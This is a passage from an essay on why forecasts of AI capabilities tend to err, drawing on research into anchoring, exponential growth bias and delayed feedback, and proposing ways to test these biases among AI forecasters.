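Unreleased models can upset a forecast, as happened in February 2026. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data on the length of tasks AI can do and found that it had already passed its inflection point, after which growth slows. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators*, OpenAI and Anthropic released models the same day that kept to the exponential trend. Those models must have existed before the paper came out, but outsiders couldn't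 test them, so this supply line was hidden from the researchers rather than ignored by them. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

Paich and Sterman's players built capacity for a market the size of the previous one, which suggests that AI forecasters will keep their predictions too close to past levels of capability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasting contests run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning. In 2021, professional superforecasters greatly underestimated future scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Forecasters in the follow-up contest for 2023 again guessed too low.

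Long-range forecasts outside AI show a similar pattern. Someone who sees a 10% chance of an event within five years, and thinks the risk will stay constant, should put the chance within 25 years at $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, most forecasters who started at 10% or more gave lower figures for longer periods than this formula implies. They may have stuck too closely to their first number or expected the risk to decline.

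Some evidence already goes against this prediction. Epoch AI found that on benchmarks related to AI research, the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the results. Many of the participants were junior AI professionals who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2040, so they may have relied less on past levels than most people do. Their accuracy shows that the error isn't universal, at least over a single year.

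A better test would vary the anchor. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which people first consider whether the average German car costs more or less than some figure, then estimate the price. Changing that figure from $30,000 to $100,000 can raise the estimates by about $35,000. Researchers could give AI forecasters the same record, ask some whether next year's score will be above 20% and others whether it will be above 80%, then ask everyone to forecast the score. If the two groups' forecasts didn't differ, anchoring would be a poor explanation for low forecasts.

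Forecasters may also learn how scores usually move without learning why. Suppose a score has gone from 10 to 20, 40 and 80. It might keep doubling forever, or it might follow an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 1,000, which would give about 10, 20, 39 and 75 at the same points. With a little noise, nobody could tell the two apart. Seven periods later, the doubling score would be at 10,240 and the S-shaped one at about 912.

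Ge and colleagues also fitted a model that separates a system's base capabilities from its reasoning, each improving at its own rate. Knowing which of these is driving the gains, and how much further it can go, gives a forecaster a reason to prefer one curve over another. Forecasters who have only followed the scores should do well until the cause of progress changes, and then do badly. If they were just as accurate immediately after a change as before it, they would have learned more than this comparison suggests.

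In Rahmandad and Gary's study, experienced managers gave up their prior beliefs less easily than other players. If this carries over to AI, experts should revise their views less than newcomers in response to the same surprise. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised their ratings of AI's impact by less than superforecasters did, but the experts had started higher, so the same news probably surprised them less. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who are also experienced, changed their forecast dates by years within months, which counts against any strong version of the prediction that experts revise less.

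Holding to a prior belief is a mistake only if the evidence should have changed it. Tetlock and colleagues therefore propose that opposing camps state in advance how likely each thinks a result is. If one camp gives the result a 50% chance and the other gives it 10%, and the result occurs, the odds in favour of the first camp should increase fivefold. Anyone who had thought the two camps equally credible should now give the first about an 83% chance of being right. An expert who had accepted those numbers but didn't then revise their view would be making this mistake.

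People who influence AI may also take credit for results that others produced, as the selector did when mentors helped her trainees succeed. An advocate who warned of a disaster that didn't happen may claim to have prevented it, even if a company had already planned the safeguard that did. If so, advocates should give their own warnings more credit than informed outsiders do. This prediction would be wrong if both groups gave the same answers about what would have happened without the warnings.

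This test could be run in a laboratory. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes a game in which people took advice from several AI systems and later said when they thought each had been wrong. The researchers recorded every suggestion and move, so a similar game could compare the credit players claim with what they actually contributed. For AI itself, there is no record of what would have happened without a particular warning.

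A direct test of transfer would have the same people do both kinds of task. Members of a forecasting panel could play the beer game, and researchers could check whether those who ignored the supply line later made larger errors about AI. With 300 people, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.06, so researchers would probably detect a true correlation of 0.2. The result would apply only to AI questions that resolve within a few years.

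### Objections to the comparison

Most forecasters don't control what they forecast, so they can't create the demand they are trying to predict. This is a good reason to set aside the laboratory results that depend on action feedback, at least for forecasters with few readers. But forecasters can still make other mistakes, since people misjudged how full the department store was even though they had no control over it.

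In other forecasting experiments, too, people predict a system without controlling it. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) draws on experiments by Afrouzi and colleagues (2023) in which people predicted the next values of a number series. Each value was part of the previous one plus a random change. People's forecasts were more biased for values further ahead, and extra information about how the series worked made no difference.

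The nearest thing to a test of these findings on AI itself concerns exponential growth. The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* reports experiments by Nathan Meikle, who teaches business there. Participants tended to underestimate AI's capabilities, and they rejected unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the rate of growth themselves. These results support applying the laboratory findings on exponential growth to AI. The experiments didn't involve delayed feedback, so they don't show whether the lessons of the beer game also apply.

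A more serious objection is that forecasters don't have to wait until 2060 to learn, because they can answer hundreds of questions that resolve within months. Todd's account of correcting his own mistakes suggests that this can work. The nuclear specialists studied by Tetlock and colleagues were ahead at 5 years and still ahead at 25.

How much forecasters can learn from early results about later ones depends on whether the two share causes. A forecaster who learns that companies' computing power usually grows faster than expected can reuse that lesson next year, and perhaps in ten years. It is much less clear that the lesson helps predict whether people will keep control of very capable AI. In the tournament, forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no relation to their views about the long-term risks, although, as explained earlier, a real relation could have gone undetected.

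Interim signals can also arrive late, because researchers have to build a test before it can produce any results. Bova models such lags in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, using METR's data on long tasks. In the simulations, continuing current practice left AI risk tracking vulnerable. A forecaster who waits for a clear evaluation result may learn of a danger some time after it arose.

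Explicit models might make forecasters' intuition unnecessary. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared experts' judgments with mechanical rules, mostly in psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. Rules do especially well when cues are weak, because they apply the cues the same way every time. Simple rules also beat Paich and Sterman's players and many of the tournament's forecasters.

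But Kahneman and Klein also list what such a rule requires, including a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions unlikely to change. Forecasting next year's benchmark scores comes fairly close to meeting these requirements. The arrival of AI that outperforms every human expert has no similar cases, unless one counts earlier technologies, and forecasters disagree about which of those are similar.

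A model can still help people avoid mistakes they would make in their heads. *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI* connects AI capabilities, public perception and regulation in feedback loops, so its users have to consider how a response to AI would change AI's later growth. It also adds up stocks correctly and projects exponential growth without flattening it. Someone still has to use their judgment to estimate how strongly the public or governments would respond.

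Other people can also criticise an explicit model before the outcome is known. An outsider found problems with the AI Futures Project's April 2025 timelines model, and the project used some of the criticisms in building the next version. Criticism is a quicker way to find a mistake than waiting for the forecast date, but it can't reveal a cause that both the modeller and the critic have overlooked.

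Combining people's forecasts could also make up for weak individual intuition, and Tetlock and colleagues found that it helped most with 25-year forecasts. But as with the tournament's medians, combining forecasts can't remove errors that forecasters share. People who learned from the same benchmark record and read one another's forecasts are likely to share some errors.

Simulations could give forecasters practice that history doesn't. Hogarth and colleagues report that people made quite accurate judgments about probabilities after watching a simulation produce many outcomes, even on problems people usually get wrong. Tetlock and colleagues suggest using simulated battlefields or financial markets to teach forecasters to recognise reinforcing and balancing loops. A forecaster could work through a thousand simulated versions of the next 34 years. But if the simulation leaves out something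 important about AI, repeated runs will only make the forecaster more confident in a mistaken view.

Finally, the delay may be much shorter than 34 years. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and if they are right, they will find out within about 13 months. That leaves time for two rounds of six-month questions, but Fu and Gonzalez's players needed about ten complete games to make most of their gains. If progress were speeding up, each round would also cover a slower period than the one it was meant to prepare them for.

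A short delay would at least let people learn whose forecast dates were right. They might have little time to use that knowledge, because the event they had hoped to prepare for would already have happened. The effects of such AI on jobs, governments and human safety could still take years to become clear.
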